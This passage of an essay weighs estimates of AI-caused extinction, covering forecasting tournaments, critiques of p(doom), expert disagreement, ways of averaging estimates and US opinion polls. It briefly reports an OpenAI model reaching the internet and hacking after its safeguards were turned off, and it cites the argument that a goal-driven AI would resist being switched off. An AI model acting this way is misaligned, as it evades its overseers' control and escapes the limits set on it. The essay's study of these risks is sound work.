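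The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with 22 people, and *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved much this time either. The institute had chosen a concerned group, who gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a sceptical group, who gave it 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty, so people can apparently agree on what to check, check it, and still disagree almost as much as before.

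They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The biggest surprise, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, came that July, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%. Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Across four questions about AI progress, including the olympiad, superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%.

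This sort of evidence is much stronger than an uneventful decade. The olympiad result alone favours the specialists' forecast by 8.6/2.3, or nearly 4 to 1. That doesn't necessarily mean the specialists are also more likely to be right about extinction.

The climate questions are a good reason to hesitate. Specialists had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. So specialists predicted faster technical progress than superforecasters in both fields, and did better in the one where progress turned out to be fast. They may have understood AI better, or they may expect most technologies to advance quickly. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. As in Tetlock's earlier work, individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would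 change. (The median of everyone's forecasts did better than a typical individual, which bears on how to combine experts' opinions.)

The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy on short-range questions was related to their views about long-run risk, and found correlations close to zero. But 38 questions are too few to be sure who the best forecasters are. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an article on the institute's work, says it takes about 100 to distinguish good forecasters reliably. With so noisy a measure of skill, a real link between accuracy and views about extinction could easily go undetected. Either way, nobody can yet use the tournament's short-range scores to decide which side to believe.

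More answers are due in 2030. They will help, but only to a degree, because a forecaster may accurately predict how fast machines will master mathematics without knowing whether people will be able to control them.

### Three routes to a probability

The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard these probability estimates. They don't object to people making such forecasts for research, or to companies using them. But they think anyone who wants a government to act on a probability must be able to justify it to a sceptic. They identify three ways to do that and argue that none works for AI extinction.

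Most estimates of risk rely on past frequencies. Insurers can disagree about which past cases are similar enough to count, but their choice doesn't change the estimate much. AI has never caused human extinction, so people have proposed estimating the risk from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps estimate whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that the difference is one of degree, since no two events are exactly alike, but they think extinction by AI is too unlike any past event to estimate this way.

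A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can give a defensible probability that an asteroid will destroy a civilisation, though this has never happened in human history. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can work out how impacts become rarer as they get bigger, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control it.

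That leaves personal judgement, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread of answers in the tournament, where a quarter of the AI specialists gave extinction at least a 12% chance and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. The written explanations contained no models that could account for the gap. Participants speculated, much as other people do, that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, or might leave the Earth alone because there are more resources in space.

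titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* discusses a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median estimate of 2% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. Members of the public may never have thought about the question, and experts with settled views would probably give steadier answers. Still, a change of format shouldn't have nearly this much effect on people who have a real estimate in mind.

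Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's track record can't make up for the lack of an argument, partly because skill may not carry over from one subject to another. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land next year, few people would start preparing. They also argue that ordinary scores can't detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who is just as good except that he never gives a probability below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet by their calculation, showing that he is worse would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

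Those totals are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, we could use the logarithmic score to tell them apart after only roughly a hundred thousand questions, which is still more than anyone will ever answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the errors are mostly overestimates. One reason is self-selection, which may affect forecasters as well as survey respondents, since people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A wish to seem modest may also inflate estimates. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

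### Two replies

The argument makes it hard to treat 3% or 10% as a measurement. It doesn't show that the risk is small, a point a reader makes well in a comment beneath the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. The reader asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the danger is negligible, and the reader asks whether policies shouldn't also help if the danger is great.

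The essay's partial answer is that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify the estimates they rely on. This is a principle about who has to prove what before a government acts. It may well be a good one, but someone could accept it and still think the chance of catastrophe is 10%.

Defenders of forecasting also reply that giving numbers makes people accountable. An expert who calls the risk "negligible" may mean one in a million or one in fifty, and can later claim to have meant either. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example that supports this, although they use it to show how confusing numbers can be. Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. If she had left out the number, they would not have noticed that she meant something different by "optimist" than they did.

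Gardner and Tetlock would take accountability much further by having both sides of a policy debate state in advance what they expect to happen and what would make them admit they were wrong. This works well for inflation or elections, but less well for p(doom). If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to hold the people who gave low estimates to account, and a century of survival would do little to prove the high estimates wrong.

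Officials may also use a number simply because they have one. During the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow discovered that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless and warned his superiors. According to Gardner and Tetlock, he learned that the commanding general already knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

### Saying how much one doesn't know

Some of the trouble comes from reducing a belief to a single number. Two people may both give catastrophe a 25% chance, one after studying it thoroughly and the other while knowing almost nothing about it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a method from risk analysis to distinguish these cases.

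Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which one has seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll? One can answer in at least three ways:

- One face in six certainly has a star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6. Lohn calls this *Belief*.
- Only two faces certainly lack a star, so up to four might have one. The *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6.
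- One of the three visible faces has a star. If the hidden faces are similar, the *probability* is 1/3.

The three hidden faces cause the gap between Belief and Plausibility. The gap narrows as they come into view, and once all six faces are visible, the three answers are the same.

Lohn suggests that AI experts do something similar by dividing their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: evidence that catastrophe will happen (C), evidence that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is C/(C + N). Consider two experts who both say 25%. The first has C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance. Her Belief and Plausibility are both 25%, and further research would be a waste of time. The second has almost no evidence either way, with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. His probability is also 25% (0.001/0.004), but his Belief is 0.1% and his Plausibility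 is 99.7%. A legislator who heard "25%" from both would probably want to act on the first expert's advice and fund more research by the second.

The second expert's 25% also depends on a debatable rule. Lohn's formula divides the unknown part in the same proportions as the known part, just as one might assume that the hidden faces of the die are like the visible ones. Dividing it evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would have given almost 50%, because when someone knows this little, the choice of rule determines nearly all of the answer.

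Lohn would keep asking experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This seems sensible and takes little extra effort, but it doesn't make the answers any easier to check. Lohn admits that the resulting measures, Belief and Plausibility, are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts may be worse at estimating them because they have had less practice. A Plausibility of 99.7% could also cause needless alarm, because it sounds like near-certainty but means only that there is hardly any evidence against a catastrophe.

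### What one can still ask of a forecaster

Nobody can show that a p(doom) is calibrated the way they can for weather forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. But one can still ask whether the person giving the estimate acts like someone who wants to be calibrated.

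Someone trying to be calibrated about AI catastrophe would give a range. "Between 2% and 20%" is less quotable than "10%", but it makes clear that the difference between 8% and 12% is too small to rely on. They would also give their reasons, which even Narayanan and Kapoor ask of forecasters. Two people may both say 10% for different reasons, and if a premise that only one of them relies on turns out to be false, only that person should change their estimate.

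They would also make predictions that can be checked within a few years, worded precisely enough for someone else to judge, and say beforehand how much each result should change their minds. Precision matters because Open Philanthropy, a foundation that reviewed past long-range forecasts, found that they were often too imprecise to assess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gives catastrophe a 10% chance. She thinks there is an 80% chance that AI systems will be running most AI research without human help by the end of 2028 if the world is heading for catastrophe, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Her estimate should rise to about 18% if this happens and fall to about 3.6% if it doesn't. If she still says 10% in 2029, either she has learned something else that cancels out the result, or her estimate was never connected to her reasons.

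There is some evidence that forecasters can learn in this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated progress. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated it.

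An upcoming test of the same kind is the tournament's question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and specialists gave it 9%. If he does, the superforecasters who thought extinction unlikely because AI would develop slowly will have to raise their estimates, but those who thought AI would have no reason to kill anyone will not.

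## How should a non-expert weigh experts who disagree?

Forecasting records can't yet show whose estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe to trust, so a layperson who hears 1% from one expert and 50% from another has to judge the experts by other means. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The novice doesn't know enough about the subject to settle the disagreement herself. Goldman compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

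Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help a novice: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, credentials and other ratings by experts, interests and biases, and track records.

### What a layperson can check

Experts' arguments are full of what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, whose truth only specialists can judge. But a novice can still watch the experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against relying on speed and polish, which debaters and well-coached witnesses can learn.

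Many arguments about AI catastrophe are in plain English, which makes them look easier to judge than they are. Anyone can understand the claim that a machine with a goal would have a reason to stop people switching it off, but it takes expertise to judge whether systems trained by present methods would behave this way. A novice who finds the claim convincing usually hasn't heard the best objections to it.

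The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful about laypeople. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can judge scientific testimony without judging the science. She says they should consider how expert the speaker is, on a scale from laypeople through scientists in other fields to active researchers and leaders in the field. They should also look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or a habit of misrepresenting opponents, and check that the speaker behaves responsibly by submitting work to peer review, sharing data and answering objections. Finally, they should find out whether the trustworthy experts agree.

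Anderson gives an example of someone failing to answer an objection. A person who denies evolution says there are no fossils of transitional species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from four-legged land animals to modern whales, and the denier repeats his claim. A reader who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

Anderson's criteria work well for climate change, her test case, but less well for AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are both at the top of her scale for neural networks, and they shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio. Yet LeCun dismisses the danger that Hinton warns about. It also isn't clear which field's scale to use, since the outcome depends partly on what governments and companies do. Hubinger posted the "more than 10%" estimate on X, without data or a method that colleagues could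 check.

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts converge. That is sensible advice about whether to accept a claim, but it helps little in estimating a probability. Someone who suspends judgement on whether AI will cause a catastrophe might put the probability at 2% or at 40%, and these call for quite different amounts of worry.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge now may later become easy for anyone to check. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Similarly, anyone can use today's AI models and see that researchers know how to build capable ones. This is a good reason to believe the researchers about what the next model will be able to do, but a weaker reason to believe them about controlling superintelligence.

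### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Suppose the novice does find someone who is more likely than she is to be right. Philosophers disagree about how complete her *deference* should be, where deference means adopting a belief because an expert holds it, without judging the reasons oneself. Zagzebski (2014) defends a strong version in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*. On her view, if I conscientiously judge that someone is more likely than I am to reach the truth, that person's belief should replace my other reasons, not just be added to them. Her book *Epistemic Authority* makes explicit that this holds whatever the belief is, so if the authority had believed something else, I would have had a reason to believe that instead.

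The main argument for this view, which Zagzebski takes from the political philosopher Joseph Raz, is that I am more accurate if I always follow the better judge, because I go back to making my own mistakes whenever I overrule her. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, recounts an experiment that Zagzebski uses as support. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and the task is to guess the next colour. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

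Lackey thinks nobody should ever treat an expert this way. A cult member may sincerely judge that his leader is a better guide to the truth than he is himself, and Zagzebski's view would then make his beliefs rational. Zagzebski argues that a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour will stop being an authority for the patient, who will trust the doctor less than her own belief that this is too many. But Lackey points out that the patient can notice the advice is absurd only by comparing it with what she already knows, which is the weighing Zagzebski wanted her to give up.

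The objection that matters most for AI is that authorities conflict. If Hinton's belief replaces all my other reasons, and LeCun's does too, I have no reasons left for choosing between them. Zagzebski answers that I must work out, by conscientious reflection, which source I trust most. She may be right, but it's hard to see how I could do that without comparing the evidence about each source.

Lackey would treat experts as advisers, much as jurors do when the prosecution and the defence each call one. An expert's word is then always one more piece of evidence, though it may be strong enough to settle the matter. Novices can still weigh this evidence, because a juror who knows nothing about gunshot residue may know a good deal about how reliable the forensic scientist is. Lackey adds that laypeople can tell which expert explains the issues more clearly and listens better, even when they can't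 tell which one is right. These are good qualities in an adviser, but an expert can also explain a mistaken view clearly.

Lackey's account suits AI better, because a layperson can't avoid comparing experts who contradict each other. Zagzebski's argument is still a useful warning against trusting one's own hunches. A reader who lowers an expert's estimate because it sounds like science fiction is relying on a hunch with no better track record than the expert's judgment. According to the headline summary of *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (Albergotti, 2026), "blindly believing" people who say AI could kill everyone means missing other real risks. But a reader can give weight to an adviser's warning or reassurance without believing it blindly.

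### When five experts count as one

Settling a disagreement by counting the experts on each side can mislead badly. Suppose a reader has a 5% credence that AI will cause a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19. An expert then warns her that a catastrophe is coming, and she thinks he is twice as likely to give this warning if it is true as if it is false. The warning doubles her odds to 2 to 19, so her credence rises to about 10%. Four more experts then give the same warning. If each warning doubles her odds again, they reach 32 to 19, and her credence is about 63%.

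But if the other four are only repeating the first, she has learned nothing new and should stay at about 10%. Many cases fall in between. For example, if each of the later warnings raises the odds by a fifth, she ends up at about 18%.

Goldman proves the point with probability theory. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' believing it. The strength of their combined testimony is

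P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

where P(X | H) is the probability that the first expert believes the claim if it is true. The second fraction is what Y adds. If Y believes whatever X believes, both of its halves are 1, and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as he is no more likely to do so when X is right than when X is wrong. To add anything, Y must have some chance of catching X's mistakes.

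Many experts who agree may provide no more evidence than one, even if none of them copied another. In an example from Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, one person tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of others go by how the chickens strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. When the one person says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the chance that it is female is still 50%, because one of the two equally reliable methods has failed. Barnett suggests asking whether a non-expert who had heard the first opinion could have predicted the second. If the non-expert could have been certain of it, the second opinion adds no evidence.

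On this test, Hubinger's agreement with Coxon was weaker support than it seemed. The two had worked for the same company, and anyone who knew that Hubinger led its alignment research could have guessed that he was worried. Similarly, if ten sceptical researchers doubt the danger because they all assume that AI will remain a tool without goals, their doubts will fail together if that assumption is wrong. If LeCun or Hinton changed his mind, that would be more informative than if he restated his view, because nobody would have predicted the change.

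In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Lackey argued in an earlier paper, which Barnett discusses, that even a copied opinion can count as evidence. If a student checks that her classmate is good at logic before copying his answer, the copy is evidence that he passed her check. Barnett agrees that the check is informative, but if we already knew its result, the copied answer would give us no further evidence. So a researcher who came to share Hinton's fears after trying hard to refute them should count for more than one who shares them only out of admiration for him.

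### Three averages of the same figures

When experts give numbers, a non-expert also has to choose among several ways to combine them. Suppose three experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 50%.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the probabilities and divide by three | 19% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the odds, take the cube root and turn the result back into a probability | 7% |
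| Median | Take the middle figure | 5% |

For the second rule, the odds are 1/99, 1/19 and 1/1. Their product is 1/1,881, and its cube root is about 1/12.3. Odds of 1 to 12.3 are a probability of about 7%.

As in the AI Impacts survey, one very high answer pulls the mean well above the median. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to very low answers. If the most sceptical expert changed her answer from 1% to 0.01%, the geometric mean would fall from 7% to under 2%, and a single answer of 0% would make it zero, whatever everyone else said. This is a serious weakness if people are bad at distinguishing tiny probabilities, as the survey of college graduates suggests they are.

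All three rules also depend on who is in the group. If two more sceptics join and each say 1%, the mean falls to 12%, the geometric mean of odds to about 3% and the median to 1%. But if they got their figure from the first sceptic, none of the results should have changed.

Averaging can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose the five experts from the earlier example, who each double the odds, all started at 5% and knew only their own piece of evidence. Each would now say about 10%, so any average would also be about 10%, even though five independent pieces of evidence would justify 63%. Averaging in effect treats the experts as if they all had the same evidence. That assumption is often closer to the truth than full independence, particularly in a field where everyone reads the same papers.

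Some experts have already adjusted their estimates for their colleagues' views. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, write in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* that Hinton's "independent personal assessment" of the risk is more than 50%. The 10% to 20% that journalists usually quote from him apparently allows for the views of less worried colleagues, so averaging it with LeCun's estimate would count those views twice.

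No rule for combining estimates is right for every group of experts. Someone who reports a combined figure should at least name the rule and list the estimates behind it, since a reader who sees only "19%" or only "5%" can't tell that both figures came from the same three people.

### Who gains from being believed

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund studies they expect to go well, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone lied. But a reader should still trust a favourable report less if a drug company paid for it.

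Nearly everyone in the argument about AI has something to gain. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, suggests that alarm may help sell AI, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. Warnings can also lead to regulation that an established company can afford and a new rival can't, which is the sort of thing Vance meant by a Trojan horse. Investors and companies that expect to profit from AI also have a reason to be reassuring, because they could lose a great deal if governments slowed it down. Outside the industry, safety organisations raise money from people who fear AI, and researchers who study its present harms compete with them for funds and attention. Goldman thinks a bias that a whole field shares is especially hard for novices to detect, because the experts they would ask about it share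 it too.

Ignoring every expert with a personal stake would leave almost nobody to listen to, so it is more useful to compare how likely an expert would be to make a claim if they believed it with how likely they would be if they didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI executive would warn the public 60% of the time if she thought the danger was serious and, because warnings help her company, 40% of the time if she didn't. She is only 1.5 times as likely to give the warning if she believes it, so it is weak evidence that she does. An employee who has to resign to give the same warning might do it 5% of the time if he believed it and 0.1% of the time if he didn't. He is 50 times as likely to give the warning if he believes it, so it is much stronger evidence that he is sincere.

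A warning against one's own interest is good evidence that the speaker believes it. It is much weaker evidence that the belief is true, since people have given up careers for all sorts of mistaken causes. There is also a selection effect, because in a company with thousands of employees, the one who resigns in public is likely to be among the most alarmed, while calmer colleagues don't post about their views. Leaving can also bring rewards, such as an audience of millions.

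The same person can speak both for and against their own interest. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic, his employer, had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and also that it was doing what it could. The second remark deserves less weight than the first because it is what an employer would like to hear. A safety researcher who concluded that the danger was small would likewise deserve particular attention, because that conclusion would weaken the case for funding his own work.

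A bad motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. If our reader who started with a 5% credence decides that a warning was pure marketing, she should ignore it and go back to 5%, but she has no reason to go lower.

### Whether working in the industry helps

Ball, a science writer, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but he objects to treating them as authorities because he thinks working in the industry makes someone less reliable on this subject. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the recent hacking by an OpenAI model, which anyone could have read about in the news. Ball thinks insiders' hopes are as unreliable as their fears. Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate and co-founder of Google DeepMind, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, to the dismay of people who develop drugs. Hinton's claims about AI and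 consciousness similarly dismay cognitive scientists.

Ball also thinks the industry's language hides who is responsible. News reports said the OpenAI model had "gone rogue". But the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom he cites, points out that the company had turned off the usual safeguards and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention.

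The best reply is that insiders learn some relevant things first. They test models before release, so they see how fast abilities are improving and how often safeguards fail. Mitchell's account isn't very reassuring either, because people could lose control of a more capable system through carelessness. Working in the industry doesn't seem to make people alarmist in general, since industry researchers were less worried than others in the surveys, though the leading laboratories may be different.

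In his own examples, Ball asks drug developers about curing disease and cognitive scientists about consciousness. This suggests a better rule than distrusting insiders: a non-expert can divide the question of extinction by expertise in the same way. AI developers probably know most about what the next models will be able to do. A biologist knows more about whether a pathogen could kill everyone, and someone who has worked in government may know more about whether officials would react in time. Nobody is an expert on all of these, so being an insider should add little weight to someone's overall estimate of the chance of extinction.

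### What the disagreement itself shows

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the disagreement among experts that AI is an immature field. Experts in a mature technical field, they argue, don't disagree this much about how a machine works. They say that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of catastrophe. But of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, Hinton and Bengio warn of disaster and LeCun dismisses the risk.

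A technology is usually safer while the science behind it is immature. When physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear weapon, because nobody can build one without understanding in detail how it works. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is an exception, because companies grow their models by training them and can make them more and more powerful without understanding how they work inside.

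This is a good argument against taking comfort from the lack of consensus. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is less convincing. Those scientists would have agreed about the effects of a war fought with bombs, whereas AI researchers disagree about machines that don't exist yet and what people will do with them. Experts in mature fields disagree about the future too. Doctors understand influenza well but still can't agree on when the next pandemic will come.

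The field's immaturity also counts against confident predictions of doom. If AI research is at the stage of alchemy, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, then the prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone also rests on an immature science. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that expert disagreement alone doesn't establish their thesis. Such disagreement counts against anyone who claims to be certain, but it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk, because experts in a young field would probably disagree about this much whether the true risk was 1% or 30%.

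They advise readers to evaluate the arguments for themselves, and add that many who dismiss the danger offer little counterargument. Readers should be wary of that last remark, since it is one side's description of the other. The sceptics in Field's survey, for example, disagreed because they expected AI to be a tool without goals. A reader evaluating the arguments should get each side's case from the people who believe it and then, as with Anderson's whales, see who answers the objections.

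## Why do the public and the experts react differently to the same risk?

Few people weigh expert testimony as carefully as Goldman or Anderson would like, and the American public is much more pessimistic about AI than the people who study it. Researchers have argued about gaps like this since the disputes over nuclear waste and pesticides, and they still disagree about which group is overlooking something the other notices.

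### Where the two groups differ

In the summer and autumn of 2024, the Pew Research Center asked US adults and AI experts the same questions. Their answers were far apart on some questions and almost identical on others (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*).

| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
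| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Highly worried about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly worried about losing human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Highly worried about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly worried about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

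The experts worry about false information and bias as much as the public does, and they trust the companies only slightly more. The widest gap is over personal benefit. None of these questions is about extinction, so the table doesn't show that experts think extinction is less likely than the public does.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) compared the two groups in more detail in *Misalignments in AI Perception*. They wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do in the next ten years, from creating many jobs to regarding humans as a threat. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 randomly chosen scenarios on six-point scales. Overall, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and felt more positive about them.

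Staff at Anthropic, a leading AI company, expect faster change than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff, but only 39% of US adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think that by then AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults took part in August 2026, and that the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now.

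The forecasts of a Nobel-level discovery are a better comparison than the answers about people's own work, because everyone was forecasting the same event, whereas a programmer and a nurse could both be right about their own jobs. If Hubinger is right that the danger comes from much more capable systems, people who expect those systems soon have more reason to worry. But the public doesn't expect faster progress than the insiders do, so expectations of faster progress can't explain its gloom.

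### What was there before September

Several polls came out in the weeks after the warnings by Coxon and Hubinger. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

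The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published their poll on 8 October. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

Opinion about the pace of AI was much the same before the warnings, so these figures may not be a reaction to them. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. The questions differed slightly, so small differences between the polls mean little. Quinnipiac asked one question twice, and the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% in March to 53% in September. Support for drastic measures isn't new either. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI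 risk, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe.

Opinion had moved more in the year before the warnings. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) notes that Quinnipiac's 55% in March was 11 points higher than in April 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which also predates the warnings, shows a similar rise, from 31% to 39%, in the share who thought AI did more harm than good. But Gallup's figure had been 40% in 2023, so the rise was more a return to earlier opinion than part of a steady trend.

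The warnings may have changed how people feel about extinction in particular, but we can't tell because Quinnipiac gives no earlier figure to compare with its 73%. This worry wasn't new either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

We also can't infer much from the 73% about how likely people think extinction is, because "could potentially" is as vague as Coxon's "could". When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median was lower than that of AI researchers, but their answers were too unstable for the difference to mean much. So there's no good evidence that the public is more worried because it thinks extinction is more likely.

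### Dread, control and familiarity

The best-known explanation for such gaps comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues. In their *psychometric* research, people rate hazards for how risky they seem and for qualities such as how dreadful, familiar or voluntary they are. The researchers look at which qualities go with high ratings of risk. In the usual reading of the results, experts judge a hazard mainly by how many people it is likely to kill, while laypeople also worry more if they dread the hazard, don't know it well, can't control it or didn't choose it.

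AI catastrophe has nearly all of these qualities. A teacher in Ohio never agreed to let anyone build superintelligence and can do almost nothing to make it safer. She can't see how it would work, and if it went wrong, her pupils would die too. So the theory predicts that she will be more worried than a researcher who gives catastrophe the same probability.

Polls give some support to the part about control. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half thought the same about promoting innovation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, makes a similar point in its title.

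Unfamiliarity with AI is a weaker explanation. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who had never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. If people feared AI because it was strange to them, wider use should have reassured them. Yet Gallup found that people said they knew more about AI but had also become more negative about it. Adults under 30 were especially negative, with 47% saying it did more harm than good. Brauner and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI.

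A defender of the theory could rightly reply that knowing a chatbot isn't the same as knowing a superintelligence. But superintelligence is unfamiliar to experts and the public alike, so unfamiliarity can't explain why they react differently.

### The costs people don't see

Howard Margolis, a public policy scholar at the University of Chicago, suspected that people first sense danger and then find the qualities that justify their feeling, which would mean the psychometric researchers had cause and effect backwards. In 1997, his *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* examined a list of 19 qualities that other researchers had drawn from Slovic's work. The list didn't include the likely number of deaths. Yet when people who fear nuclear waste are asked about it, they say that it could kill someone, and seldom begin by saying that the risk is involuntary.

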